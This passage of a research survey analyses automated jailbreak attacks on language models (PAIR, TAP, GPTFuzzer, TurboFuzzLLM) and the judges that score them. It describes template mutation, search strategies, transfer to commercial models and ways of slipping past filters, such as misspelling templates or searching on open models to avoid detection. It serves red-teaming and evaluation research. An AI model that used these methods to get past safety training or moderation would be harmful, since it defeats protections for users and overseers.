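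They also labelled the replies by hand, without knowing which attack had produced them. By their labels, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 fell from the judge's 90% to 74%, while PAIR's stayed at 60%. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP fell to 76% and PAIR rose to 58%. The judge had apparently missed some of PAIR's jailbreaks, even though its measured false negative rate was zero. TAP still led on every target, but its lead on these two was less than half as large as under the judge's labels. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, includes a comparison in which the choice of judge or cutoff changed which model looked more robust.

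Fifty requests is also a small set, and TAP was designed using it. The TAP paper therefore adds a second set of 123 requests, built after the other experiments were finished. On this set, TAP succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4 and 85% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 60% and 52% for PAIR. This suggests that TAP's lead doesn't come only from tuning to the first set. But an uncensored language model wrote the new requests as variants of the old ones, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of request.

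All of these experiments limited the target's replies to 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so the judge often rated only the opening of an answer. The limit could hide a later refusal or cut off an answer before it became useful. Both attacks faced the same limit, so it probably affects the absolute success rates more than the comparison. Later tests don't always favour TAP. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), for example, reports 60% for both attacks on Llama-3.1-70B.

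### Which part does the work?

Mehrotra and colleagues tested branching and off-topic pruning separately on GPT-4 Turbo. With PAIR, which has neither, this gives four combinations:

| Attack | Branching | Off-topic pruning | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | yes | yes | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP without off-topic pruning | yes | no | 72% | 55.4 |
| TAP without branching | no | yes | 48% | 33.1 |
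| PAIR | no | no | 44% | 47.1 |

Removing the off-topic check lowered success, even though the attack then sent more than twice as many prompts. This variant still kept only ten prompts after each round. The judge's instructions assign the lowest score to both refusals and irrelevant answers, so an on-topic prompt that the target refused can tie with an off-topic one. With enough off-topic prompts, TAP may delete every on-topic prompt. Against the cinema assistant, it could end up with ten questions about audience reactions and none about the ending, and the attacker would then write variations of those ten.

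The drop from 84% to 72% amounts to six requests, so chance may account for some of it. The saving in queries is clearer.

Removing branching had a much larger effect, but the comparison is not straightforward. A single chain sends at most ten prompts, far fewer than a tree. To compensate, Mehrotra and colleagues ran the variant without branching 40 times on each request and counted a success if any run succeeded. That allowed up to 400 queries per request, but the average was 33.1. Even if all the queries had gone to failed requests, each of those requests would have used only about 64 across its 40 runs, or fewer than two per run.

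This is likely because the off-topic check kept ending the chains. A tree that loses one of its four new prompts can continue with the other three, but a chain ends when its only new prompt is removed. So part of the benefit of branching is that the search can continue after the check removes a prompt. Without branching, the variant was close to repeatedly starting over, with a filter for off-topic prompts.

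The result is therefore relevant to whether an attacker gains anything by building on failed attempts. In the Google DeepMind experiment, independent first attempts beat an adaptive attacker. Here, nearly independent attempts reached a 48% success rate, while a tree that built on earlier prompts reached 84% with fewer queries on average. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Vicuna's first prompts were often near-copies of one another, which makes independent attempts less useful, and TAP may have spent more queries on the hardest requests. A direct test would send the same number of on-topic first prompts, written to be as varied as possible, and compare the success rates.

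It is also unclear how much TAP gains from keeping the highest-scoring prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues tried a judge that gave only two scores, success or failure. Since a success ends the search, every prompt that reached the final pruning step had the same score, and TAP had to choose among them arbitrarily. This version succeeded on 86% of requests with 23.4 queries, practically the same as the ten-point version. At least on this target, TAP apparently worked as well without ranking failures by how close they came to success. Most searches ended so early that it may rarely have mattered which prompts TAP kept.

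Elaborate instructions for the attacker weren't essential to TAP's success. A simpler system prompt, without the worked examples or the written critique, lowered the success rate only from 84% to 82%, still far above PAIR's 44% with its full instructions. However, the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 35.0.

The quality of the judge mattered far more. When GPT-3.5 did both the off-topic check and the scoring, TAP's success rate fell to 4%, because GPT-3.5 misclassified replies as jailbreaks and ended the search after 4.4 queries on average. With Llama Guard, which scored replies but did no off-topic check, TAP reached 26%.

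### Transfer and a filter on the replies

TAP's prompts don't seem to transfer better than PAIR's. Mehrotra and colleagues took the prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 42 from TAP and 22 from PAIR, and tried them on other models:

| New target | TAP prompts that transferred | PAIR prompts that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 33 of 42 (79%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| GPT-4 | 24 of 42 (57%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |
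| GPT-4o | 34 of 42 (81%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6 of 42 (14%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| Llama-2 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 22 |

TAP usually produced more prompts that worked on other models because it started with more successful prompts. The share that transferred was often higher for PAIR, perhaps because, as Mehrotra and colleagues suggest, PAIR succeeds mainly on requests that are easy on any model. The shares are probably too high for both attacks. GPT-4's ratings varied between calls, so the researchers had it rate each reply ten times and counted a transfer if any rating indicated a jailbreak.

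They also put Llama Guard between the target and the attacker. If the classifier marked a reply as unsafe, the attacker received a standard refusal instead. In the cinema example, a second program would read each reply and block any that gave away the plot. To succeed, an attack had to produce a reply that Llama Guard passed and GPT-4 rated as a complete jailbreak. Llama Guard's errors make this easier. In a test by Chao and colleagues, it missed 47% of the replies that human annotators considered jailbreaks.

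When a filter protected GPT-4 Turbo, TAP's success rate fell only from 84% to 80%, while PAIR's fell from 44% to 22%. With the filter in place, TAP succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-4 and 96% on GPT-4o, compared with 39% and 76% for PAIR. TAP's average number of queries on GPT-4 Turbo rose to 33.9, which suggests that it often got past the filter by searching a little longer.

PAIR may have searched less than TAP on the protected GPT-4 Turbo, where its reported average was 15.3 queries. If each failed request had used the usual 60 queries, the 78% that failed would have brought the average to at least 47. Either many PAIR runs stopped early or the average leaves out the failures. If many runs stopped early, PAIR's shorter search partly explains the gap between its 22% success rate and TAP's 80%.

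On Claude 3 Opus, PAIR did slightly better than TAP with the filter (48% to 44%), but PAIR reached only 24% without it. Blocking replies can't make a model easier to jailbreak with the same prompts, so the doubling must come from differences between the two PAIR runs. A gap of similar size between TAP and PAIR on a single target could also come from such differences.

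## How do template attacks work, and how does GPTFuzzer find new templates?

Unlike PAIR and TAP, GPTFuzzer starts from human-written jailbreak templates. Many of these already worked on some 2023 models without any search.

### Templates written by people

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 accounts kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. GPTFuzzer's templates come from the site JailbreakChat. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), users uploaded templates, the site vetted them briefly, and other users voted on whether they worked.

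In a typical template, the text around the slot is a scenario that gives the model a role or a situation. To attack the cinema assistant, someone might write a scene where a film's crew meet years later and reminisce about the last day of shooting, with a blank for the film's title. Shen and colleagues found that the jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of the ordinary prompts people shared, so the scenario is usually much longer than the request.

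*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) sorted 78 templates from JailbreakChat by technique. About 97% relied on pretending, such as role-play or a supposed experiment. About 18% claimed special privileges, for example by telling the model to enter a mode without restrictions, and 6% disguised the request as another task, such as translation. The shares add up to more than 100% because many templates combined techniques. PAIR's successes on Vicuna also came mostly from role-play.

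Templates go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues tested four versions of DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a family of templates that gives ChatGPT an unrestricted persona. Version 5.0, from late February 2023, worked in 93 of 200 attempts, while version 9.0, from early March, worked in all 200. Version 5.0's 93 successes include all 50 attempts on political campaigning and government decisions, topics that ChatGPT did not restrict and on which all 78 templates in the study succeeded every time. On the other topics, version 5.0 worked in only 43 of 150 attempts (29%). Liu and colleagues think OpenAI had begun to block the older versions.

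Yu and colleagues took 77 templates from this collection. They wanted templates that would accept any question and work in a single message, so they left out those that needed rewriting for each question and converted multi-message ones into one message. They then tried every template on 100 questions, whose subjects ranged from bank robbery to childish pranks:

| Target model | Questions broken by at least one template | Best template | Best five templates | Average number of templates that worked per question |
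|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100 of 100 | 99% | 100% | 57.1 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, June 2023) | 100 of 100 | 99% | 100% | 22.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 54 of 100 | 20% | 47% | 0.96 |

The "best five" column counts a question as broken if any of the five templates works, so it allows five attempts per question. Yu and colleagues picked the best templates after seeing the results, so an attacker without them would probably do worse. Even so, an attacker needed no search algorithm to jailbreak ChatGPT in mid-2023. Llama-2 was much harder to jailbreak, and 47 of the 77 templates never worked on it.

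### What happens when the model changes

Yu and colleagues describe a template that worked on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but failed on the June version. When they added some text to the beginning, it worked on both. The update apparently taught the model to resist that template, or a similar one, without fixing the underlying weakness.

The June model was generally more resistant. On average, 51.6 of the 77 templates worked on each question in March, compared with 22.4 in June. The success rates of seven templates fell by more than 90 percentage points. But at least one template still worked on each question, and the best template still worked on 99 of them, so the update would barely have hindered an attacker who knew which template to use.

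Shen and colleagues found almost no change over the same months. In their tests, the average success rate on GPT-3.5 was 69% in March and 67% in June, and it fell to 10% only with the November version. They used different templates, questions and judging methods, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of their questions without a jailbreak. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

The November model refused even to add one and one when the request was inside a template that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that reacted to the templates themselves. If so, it was easy to get around. Rewording the templates with a language model raised their average success rate from 10% to as much as 38%, and misspelling 5% of the words had about the same effect. The best template's success rate rose from 48% to 86% with typing errors in 10% of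 its words. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewrites to improve on the original.

### How GPTFuzzer searches

GPTFuzzer automates this kind of rewriting with fuzzing, a software testing method dating from 1990 that feeds a program many random or partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. Later fuzzers start with a few useful inputs, called seeds, and make small changes to them. AFL, the fuzzer that inspired GPTFuzzer, keeps a changed input if it makes the program run code that earlier inputs had not reached, so the collection of inputs covers more of the program over time.

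GPTFuzzer has no such view inside the target, so it relies on the reply alone. It repeats five steps until it runs out of queries or meets its goal:

1. It chooses a template from a pool, which at first contains only the human-written ones.
2. A language model changes, or "mutates", the template. Yu and colleagues used GPT-3.5, at a temperature of one for variety.
3. GPTFuzzer inserts a question into the slot and sends the prompt to the target.
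4. A judge, here a small classifier that Yu and colleagues trained for the purpose, decides whether the reply is a jailbreak.
5. If it is, the new template joins the pool. Otherwise GPTFuzzer discards it.

GPTFuzzer uses the target's replies only to decide which templates to keep and which to change next. Unlike PAIR's attacker, the model that rewrites the templates never sees those replies, so it doesn't need to be able to work out why an attempt failed.

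GPTFuzzer can work on one question at a time, stopping at the first success, or on a whole set of questions. With a set, it tries each new template on every question, and the template's reward is the share of questions on which it succeeds. A template that succeeds on only one question in 100 still joins the pool.

There are five ways to change a template, which Yu and colleagues call mutation operators:

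- Generate writes a new template in a similar style but with different content. The film crew's reunion might become a lecture at a film school.
- Crossover blends two templates into one.
- Expand adds three sentences to the beginning.
- Shorten condenses long sentences, which helps if the target limits the length of a prompt.
- Rephrase rewrites every sentence but keeps the meaning.

Expand adds text only at the beginning of a template because GPT-3.5 was bad at inserting it anywhere else. Yu and colleagues rated GPT-3.5's output from 0 to 3, and it averaged 2.6 for adding an opening and 0.2 for inserting text into the template. GPT-4 could do both but took almost three times as long, so they used GPT-3.5.

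"Template" can also mean a chat template, the formatting that shows a model which text comes from the system, the user or the model itself. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) fuzzes chat templates, changing their role markers and separators rather than a story with a slot.

### Choosing which template to change

GPTFuzzer could choose templates at random or take them in turn, but it would then spend as many queries on bad templates as on good ones. If it always chose the most successful template so far, it might miss a better one that it had hardly tried. A standard compromise is the upper confidence bound (UCB), which gives each template the score

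$$\text{score} = \bar r + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

and chooses the highest. Here $\bar r$ is the template's average reward, $n$ is the number of times the search has chosen it, and $N$ is the total number of rounds. The second term is a bonus for templates that the search has rarely chosen, and the constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose the search has run for 100 rounds with $c = 0.5$. The film-crew template has an average reward of 0.6 after 40 tries, and a newer film-quiz template has an average of 0.3 after two. The film-crew template scores $0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84$ and the film-quiz template scores $0.3 + 0.88 = 1.18$, so the search chooses the film-quiz template. If that template kept averaging 0.3, its score would fall below the film-crew template's after six more tries.

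Yu and colleagues worried that UCB would still concentrate on the descendants of a few early successes, so they developed MCTS-Explore, a variant of Monte Carlo tree search. It arranges the templates in a family tree, with the human-written ones just below the root and each successful new version below the template it came from. The search starts at the root and moves to the child with the highest score, using a version of the formula above in which $N$ counts visits to the parent. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search continues until it reaches a template with no descendants, then changes that template.

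MCTS-Explore makes three changes:

- At each step down the tree, it has a fixed chance of stopping early and using the template it has reached. Otherwise, a good template could never be chosen again once it had a successful descendant.
- It reduces the reward for success in proportion to the length of the path from the root, so that one family line doesn't take over the search.
- It sets a minimum reward, so that a successful template never gets a zero or negative reward because of its long ancestry.

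For a template that works at least once, the adjusted reward is

$$\max(r - \alpha\,\ell,\ \beta)$$

where $r$ is the original reward, $\ell$ is the length of the path, $\alpha$ is the penalty per step and $\beta$ is the minimum. In a revised version of the paper, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Fuzzer*, set $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.2$ and the chance of stopping early to 10%. Suppose a new template works on 90% of the questions. If it comes directly from a human-written one, the path has a length of two (counting the root), and the reward is 0.7. With a path of length five, the reward is 0.4.

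With these settings, when GPTFuzzer attacks a whole set of questions, a direct descendant of a human-written template gets a reward of 0.2 whether it succeeds on 1% of the questions or 40%. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish poor templates from mediocre ones, though it does distinguish good ones from excellent ones. This may not matter much in practice, since Yu and colleagues report that results were fairly stable for $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 and $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5.

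### Results on Llama-2

Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer on Llama-2-7B, the target that had resisted most of the human-written templates. In one test, they allowed up to 500 queries for each of the 46 questions on which every human-written template had failed. In another, they searched for templates that would work on all 100 questions, with a total of 50,000 queries, enough to try about 500 new templates.

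| Starting templates | Resistant questions broken | Average queries per question | Best template, 100 questions | Best five templates, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| Those that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The five most successful | 46 of 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| Those that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

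The search did better than the human-written templates in every case. The best human-written template reached 20%, and the best five reached 47%. The search started from these same templates, so changing them helped.

The average of 22 queries is misleadingly low because it excludes the queries used to find the five most successful templates. Yu and colleagues found them by trying all 77 templates on all 100 questions, which took 7,700 queries to Llama-2. Divided among the 46 resistant questions, that adds 167 queries each, for a total of about 190. Starting with all 77 templates took 178 queries per question and needed no preliminary test. Starting with the five best therefore saves queries only for someone who already knows which they are or has many more questions to ask.

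More surprisingly, the search also did well when it started from the 47 templates that had never worked. It eventually got answers to 21 of the resistant questions, and with the larger budget it produced templates about as good as the others. Yu and colleagues suggest that the failed templates contain sound techniques in a form too weak for Llama-2, or in wording that its training had covered. On ChatGPT, the search started from three failed templates and found one that worked on all 100 questions.

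The same test went worse on Vicuna-7B, where the best template reached about 40%, even though this model was the easiest target for human-written templates. Only one of the 77 human-written templates had failed completely on Vicuna-7B, so the search had a single starting point. Variety among the starting templates may therefore matter more than whether they already work.

In the tests on all 100 questions, templates were scored on the same questions used to find them. This tends to exaggerate success, since the best of 500 templates ranks first partly because it happens to suit those questions.

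For a harder test in the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues chose 100 questions on which none of the 77 templates worked against either Llama-2-7B or a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. They ran each experiment five times. With up to 500 queries per question, the search found working templates for about 97 of the questions on GPT-3.5 and 90 on Llama-2. It averaged 225 queries on GPT-3.5 and 345 on Llama-2, at roughly five or six cents per question. In a search across the whole set, the best template worked on 89% of the questions on GPT-3.5 and 58% on Llama-2.

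### Transfer to other models

To find templates that also work on new questions and other models, Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer on ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together. They tested each new template with 100 questions on all three models and added it to the pool only if it jailbroke each model on at least one question. After 80,000 queries, they tested the five best templates on 100 other questions.

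With five attempts per question, the templates succeeded on more than 90% of questions against Claude 2, about 95% against PaLM 2, and just over 60% against both GPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They reached about 80% against Llama-2-70B, a much larger relative of one of the models used in the search. Success on new questions suggests the templates weren't merely tuned to the original set.

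The five best human-written templates came second on the commercial models, ahead of GCG's suffixes. Another method, Masterkey, had ChatGPT rewrite the best human-written template without feedback from the target, and did about as well as the human-written templates. Rewriting alone therefore seems to gain little against these models, and GPTFuzzer's advantage seems to come from testing many rewrites and building on the ones that work. The comparison is uneven, though, since Masterkey got five rewrites and GPTFuzzer tried more than 250 templates.

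In the 2024 version, the templates again transferred well to most models, including PaLM 2 and the larger Llama-2 models, where the best five got harmful answers to more than 80% of the questions. They did worst on Gemini 1.0, then a very recent model. Yu and colleagues guess that Google had tested it extensively against such attacks.

### Which parts of the search matter?

Both versions of the paper compare ways of choosing templates on Llama-2-7B. Each pair of figures gives the success rate of the best template and of the best five:

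| Selection rule | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% / 55% | 34% / 56% |
| Each template in turn | 29% / 59% | 29% / 57% |
| UCB | 55% / 81% | 54% / 82% |
| Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search | not in the test | 50% / 78% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% / 87% | 58% / 85% |

Most of the gain comes from favouring templates that have already worked, which UCB does with a one-line formula. MCTS-Explore adds only three to six points over UCB. Its results had a standard deviation of about three points across the five runs in 2024, so its lead is plausible but small.

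In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested GPTFuzzer's mutation operators by running the search with one at a time. The best template's success rate ranged from 23% with only shorten to 47% with only crossover, compared with 60% with all five operators. In 2024, they removed one operator at a time instead, and the best template still reached between 51% and 56%, compared with 58% for the full set. Removing expand or crossover lowered the rate most. These results suggest that the search needs some variety in how it changes templates, but that no single operator is essential.

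Expand and crossover also produced about half of the templates in the 2023 experiments. Both tend to make templates longer, and Yu and colleagues suggest that safety-trained models may be more vulnerable to long ones. The human-written templates offer little support for this, since Shen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and success (0.16, not statistically significant).

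### What GPTFuzzer can't do

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that GPTFuzzer depends on human-written templates and tends to produce variations with similar wording and structure. It is therefore unlikely to discover a completely new kind of attack. They suggest that a language model could write the starting templates instead. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), who developed the later fuzzing attack *PAPILLON*, also criticise the reliance on hand-written templates and add that long prompts make each query more expensive.

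Another weakness is that GPTFuzzer doesn't change the question. The prompt still contains the customer's original question about the ending, however elaborate the story about the film crew, so a keyword filter could catch it. PAIR and TAP can disguise the request itself. A filter for known templates is less promising, because its list would never be complete and it might block legitimate prompts.

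GPTFuzzer also sends many queries, and a company that notices the traffic could block the account. An attacker can reduce this risk by searching on an open model and using only the finished templates on the commercial model. The judge sometimes makes mistakes, which can add a useless template to the pool or discard a good one.

### TurboFuzzLLM

Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TURBOFUZZLLM*, set out to make GPTFuzzer practical for routine testing at Amazon Web Services. They found that it had too few ways of changing a template, that its templates often broke the same easy questions, and that it wasted queries by trying every template on every question. Their version keeps the basic loop but makes several changes:

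- It adds five mutation operators. One tells the target to avoid the usual phrases of a refusal, and another adds an agreeable opening for the target to continue. A third, called transfer mutation, shows the rewriting model a successful template beside its human-written ancestor and asks it to make the same kind of change to a different template.
- It learns which operators work best on the descendants of each human-written template, and chooses those more often.
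- It abandons a template after a run of failures, at most 20 in a row. It can return to the template later and try it on the questions it skipped.
- It tries the original templates first, in case some questions need no search.

Goel and colleagues compared the two attacks on 200 HarmBench questions with a total of 4,000 queries, or 20 per question. Both attacks stopped asking a question once a jailbreak had succeeded on it, an improvement that the researchers also added to GPTFuzzer. The query counts below include failed attempts.

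| Target model | GPTFuzzer: questions broken | TurboFuzzLLM: questions broken | GPTFuzzer: queries per jailbreak | TurboFuzzLLM: queries per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 98% | 73.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 34% | 100% | 60.3 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 100% | 34.8 | 13.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 100% | 100% | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 36% | 100% | 57.1 | 10.2 |

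A budget of 4,000 queries is very unfavourable to GPTFuzzer. If each template is tried on all 200 questions, the budget covers only 20 templates, fewer than the 77 human-written ones that the original search started with. In its own paper, GPTFuzzer had 500 queries per question. When Goel and colleagues raised the total to 20,000, its success rate on GPT-4o rose from 28% to 69%, while TurboFuzzLLM reached 100%. So the new version is clearly more efficient, but its 70-point lead at the smaller budget is weak evidence of what GPTFuzzer can eventually find.

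The rule for abandoning templates accounted for much of the improvement. Without it, TurboFuzzLLM's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 98% to 31%, almost the same as GPTFuzzer's. The rule limits a useless template to 20 queries instead of 200, but it sometimes discards a template that could have helped. For instance, a template that works on 5% of questions has about a 36% chance of failing on the first 20. Removing all the new operators lowered the success rate to 54%, and removing the new selection rules lowered it to 76%.

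TurboFuzzLLM got the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to answer 80% of the questions within 4,000 queries, and all of them within about 8,000.

Goel and colleagues then tried the finished templates on the 100 requests of JBB-Behaviors, without any further search. On GPT-4o, the best template worked on 69% of the requests, the best five together on 92% and the full collection on 97%. The last figure allows up to 38 attempts per request, one for each template the search had found for GPT-4o. Goel and colleagues call these requests unseen, but JBB-Behaviors overlaps with the set used in the search, so the search may have included a few of them.

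The TurboFuzzLLM paper also used its attack to train Gemma 7B to refuse jailbreak prompts. The training data paired 1,171 prompts that had jailbroken the model with safe answers it had given to the same questions. After this training, TurboFuzzLLM jailbroke the model on 26% of the HarmBench questions, down from 100%, and the number of queries per jailbreak rose from 6.9 to 75.9. The old templates also worked less often, with the best one's success rate on JBB-Behaviors falling from 75% to 16%.

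This is a large improvement, but Goel and colleagues tested Gemma on the same two sets of questions they had used to train it. It may have learned to refuse only those questions, and we can't tell from these results how it would respond to others. Goel and colleagues also don't report how often the trained model refuses harmless requests, as GPT-3.5 did when asked to add one and one.

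## How is a successful attack recognised, and how much does the judge change the result?

The success rates of PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer measure how many replies a judge accepted as successful. PAIR used GPT-4 or Llama Guard as the judge, and GPTFuzzer used a small classifier. These judges make different mistakes, and when an attack rarely works, the mistakes can outnumber the real jailbreaks.

### Kinds of judge

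The simplest judge searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts any reply without one as a jailbreak. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same reply. But it records a success if the cinema assistant ignores the question and chats about popcorn, and a failure if the assistant apologises and then describes the last scene.

Llama Guard, the HarmBench classifier and GPTFuzzer's judge are trained classifiers, which learn from labelled examples how to sort replies. Companies' moderation services are also trained classifiers, but they look for harmful content rather than for an answer to the request. Yu and colleagues point out that advice to assemble a skilled team and plan carefully contains no toxic words, yet it answers a question about how to commit a crime.

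A general language model can also judge if it receives the request, the reply and a written rubric. PAIR's scale from 1 to 10 works like this. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, use a more structured rubric, in which the model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

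Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. If the assistant says only that the hero's fate is shocking, it hasn't refused, but its reply scores low because it isn't specific. The rubric doesn't directly measure whether the answer is true, so an invented ending told in convincing detail could still score well.

Researchers test all of these judges against human labels, which are expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on labels for 1,361 replies, taking the median of five people's ratings for each. Their automated judge could score a dozen attacks on 313 requests for less than a dollar. People also disagree about borderline replies, though the three experts who labelled replies for Chao and colleagues reached 95% agreement.

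### Where success begins

Before training their classifier, Yu and colleagues labelled replies by hand using four grades. In the cinema example, these would be:

- Full refusal: the assistant declines to discuss the ending.
- Partial refusal: it plays the critic, as the prompt asked, but doesn't reveal the ending.
- Partial compliance: it reveals the ending but adds a warning about spoilers.
- Full compliance: it reveals the ending without any warning.

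Partial and full compliance count as jailbreaks. A warning makes no difference, since the attacker has the answer either way.

Other scales use "partial" to mean that the answer is incomplete, and they differ on whether such an answer counts as a success. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a pilot study of 15 conversations, requires a score of at least 4 on a five-point scale, which excludes general information that nobody could act on. *The Trojan Knowledge* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2026) separates full success, partial success, refusal and "vacuous" replies, which have a harmful tone but no usable detail. In its test of TAP against Claude Haiku 4.5 on HarmBench requests, 10% of the results were full successes and another 12% were partial, so counting partial successes raises TAP's success rate from 10% to 22%.

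### How often judges are wrong

A judge's false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it counts as jailbreaks, and its false negative rate is the share of real jailbreaks that it misses. Chao and colleagues measured both rates on 100 pairs of prompts and replies, while Yu and colleagues used 1,540 replies from ChatGPT.

| Judge | Labels from | Agreement with people | False positives | False negatives |
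|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Chao and colleagues | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Chao and colleagues | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Llama Guard | Chao and colleagues | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| Refusal phrases | Chao and colleagues | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| RoBERTa, GPTFuzzer's classifier | Yu and colleagues | 96% | 3% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | Yu and colleagues | 92% | 8% | 8% |
| Refusal phrases | Yu and colleagues | 71% | 9% | 66% |
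| OpenAI's moderation service | Yu and colleagues | 68% | 3% | 87% |

The percentages from Chao and colleagues imply that their set had 43 jailbreaks and 57 failures. GPT-4's 16% is nine replies and Llama Guard's 7% is four, so the difference is uncertain. They chose Llama Guard for their 2024 experiments because they thought avoiding false positives was more important than catching every jailbreak. It is also an open model, so other researchers can reproduce its verdicts.

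RoBERTa was 96% accurate on questions it hadn't seen in training, but the replies came from the same target model and the same 77 templates as the training data. GPTFuzzer then used it to judge replies from other models and replies to rewritten templates, where it may be less accurate. Matching refusal phrases was 71% accurate, but about 65% of the replies in this test were failed attacks, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been nearly as accurate.

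Checking replies for refusal phrases can undercount or overcount successful attacks. In the test by Yu and colleagues, it missed two thirds of the jailbreaks, probably because many of those replies contained warnings. On a mixed set of 17 attacks, Souly and colleagues found that phrase matching scored replies an average of 0.48 higher than people did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that its ranking of the attacks correlated negatively with the correct one. PAIR's scoring prompt rated replies 0.15 too high on average, while the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric were each within about 0.01 of the human average.

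More recent tests disagree about how good the better judges are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of replies in one set and 95% in the other. StrongREJECT came second on both sets and HarmBench third. JADES's developers also built one of the sets, but JADES did just as well on the other, which the developers of a rival judge built.

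A judge with high accuracy can still produce many false positives. In Mu's second set, 73 of 330 replies were jailbreaks, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time, but about a third of the replies it called jailbreaks were false positives.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much lower accuracy for judges. It compares four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models, with PAIR among the attacks. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, many judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier had matched people on 88% of replies in Mu's first set, but here it was right on only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to undisguised requests.

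Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the replies. They labelled only those that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result doesn't mean that judges are useless on ordinary sets of replies. But it does suggest that a second judge may add little information about a reply that has already fooled the first. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The text gives 78%, which doesn't fit those counts.)

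### What the errors do to a success rate

If an attack gets one reply per request and truly succeeds at a rate $t$, the judge will report

$$t(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-t)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

where FNR and FPR are its false negative and false positive rates. With the rates measured by Chao and colleagues, this gives:

| True success rate | Reported by GPT-4 | Reported by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 7% |
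| 5% | 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 55% | 30% |
| 90% | 85% | 48% |

If 50% of attacks succeed, GPT-4's estimate of the success rate is nearly right and Llama Guard's is 20 points too low, but at least 85% of the jailbreaks that either judge flags are real. If only 5% succeed, GPT-4 flags four times as many jailbreaks as there are, and fewer than a quarter of those it flags are real. Llama Guard's total is closer, but more than 70% of the jailbreaks it flags are false. False positives therefore matter most on well-defended models, where attacks seldom succeed.

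Judge errors also shrink the measured differences between models. A true gap of 10 points appears as 7.7 points when GPT-4 is the judge and 4.6 when Llama Guard is, if each judge makes errors at the same rate on both models.

The formula can't be run backwards to correct PAIR's published results. With Llama Guard's error rates, every score should fall between 7% and 53%, but PAIR scored 88% on Vicuna and 0% on Claude 2.1 with that judge. The zero is probably due to the kind of failure, as Claude's refusals may have been clearer than the failed replies in the test set, so Llama Guard rarely misclassified them as jailbreaks. The 88% is possible because PAIR gets up to 90 attempts per request.

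### When the judge is part of the attack

As with TAP, a false positive ends PAIR's search and counts as a success. If the judge misses a jailbreak, PAIR only loses a query and can try again, so a false negative often doesn't change the final success rate. The chance of at least one false positive, however, grows with the number of attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 0.5% of failed replies, independently of one another, it will accept at least one of 90 failed replies about 36% of the time.

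The effect is larger for Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of reported jailbreaks that are real. In one comparison, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least after this correction. The correction is crude because a request with twenty flagged replies is more likely to have produced a real jailbreak than a request with one. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

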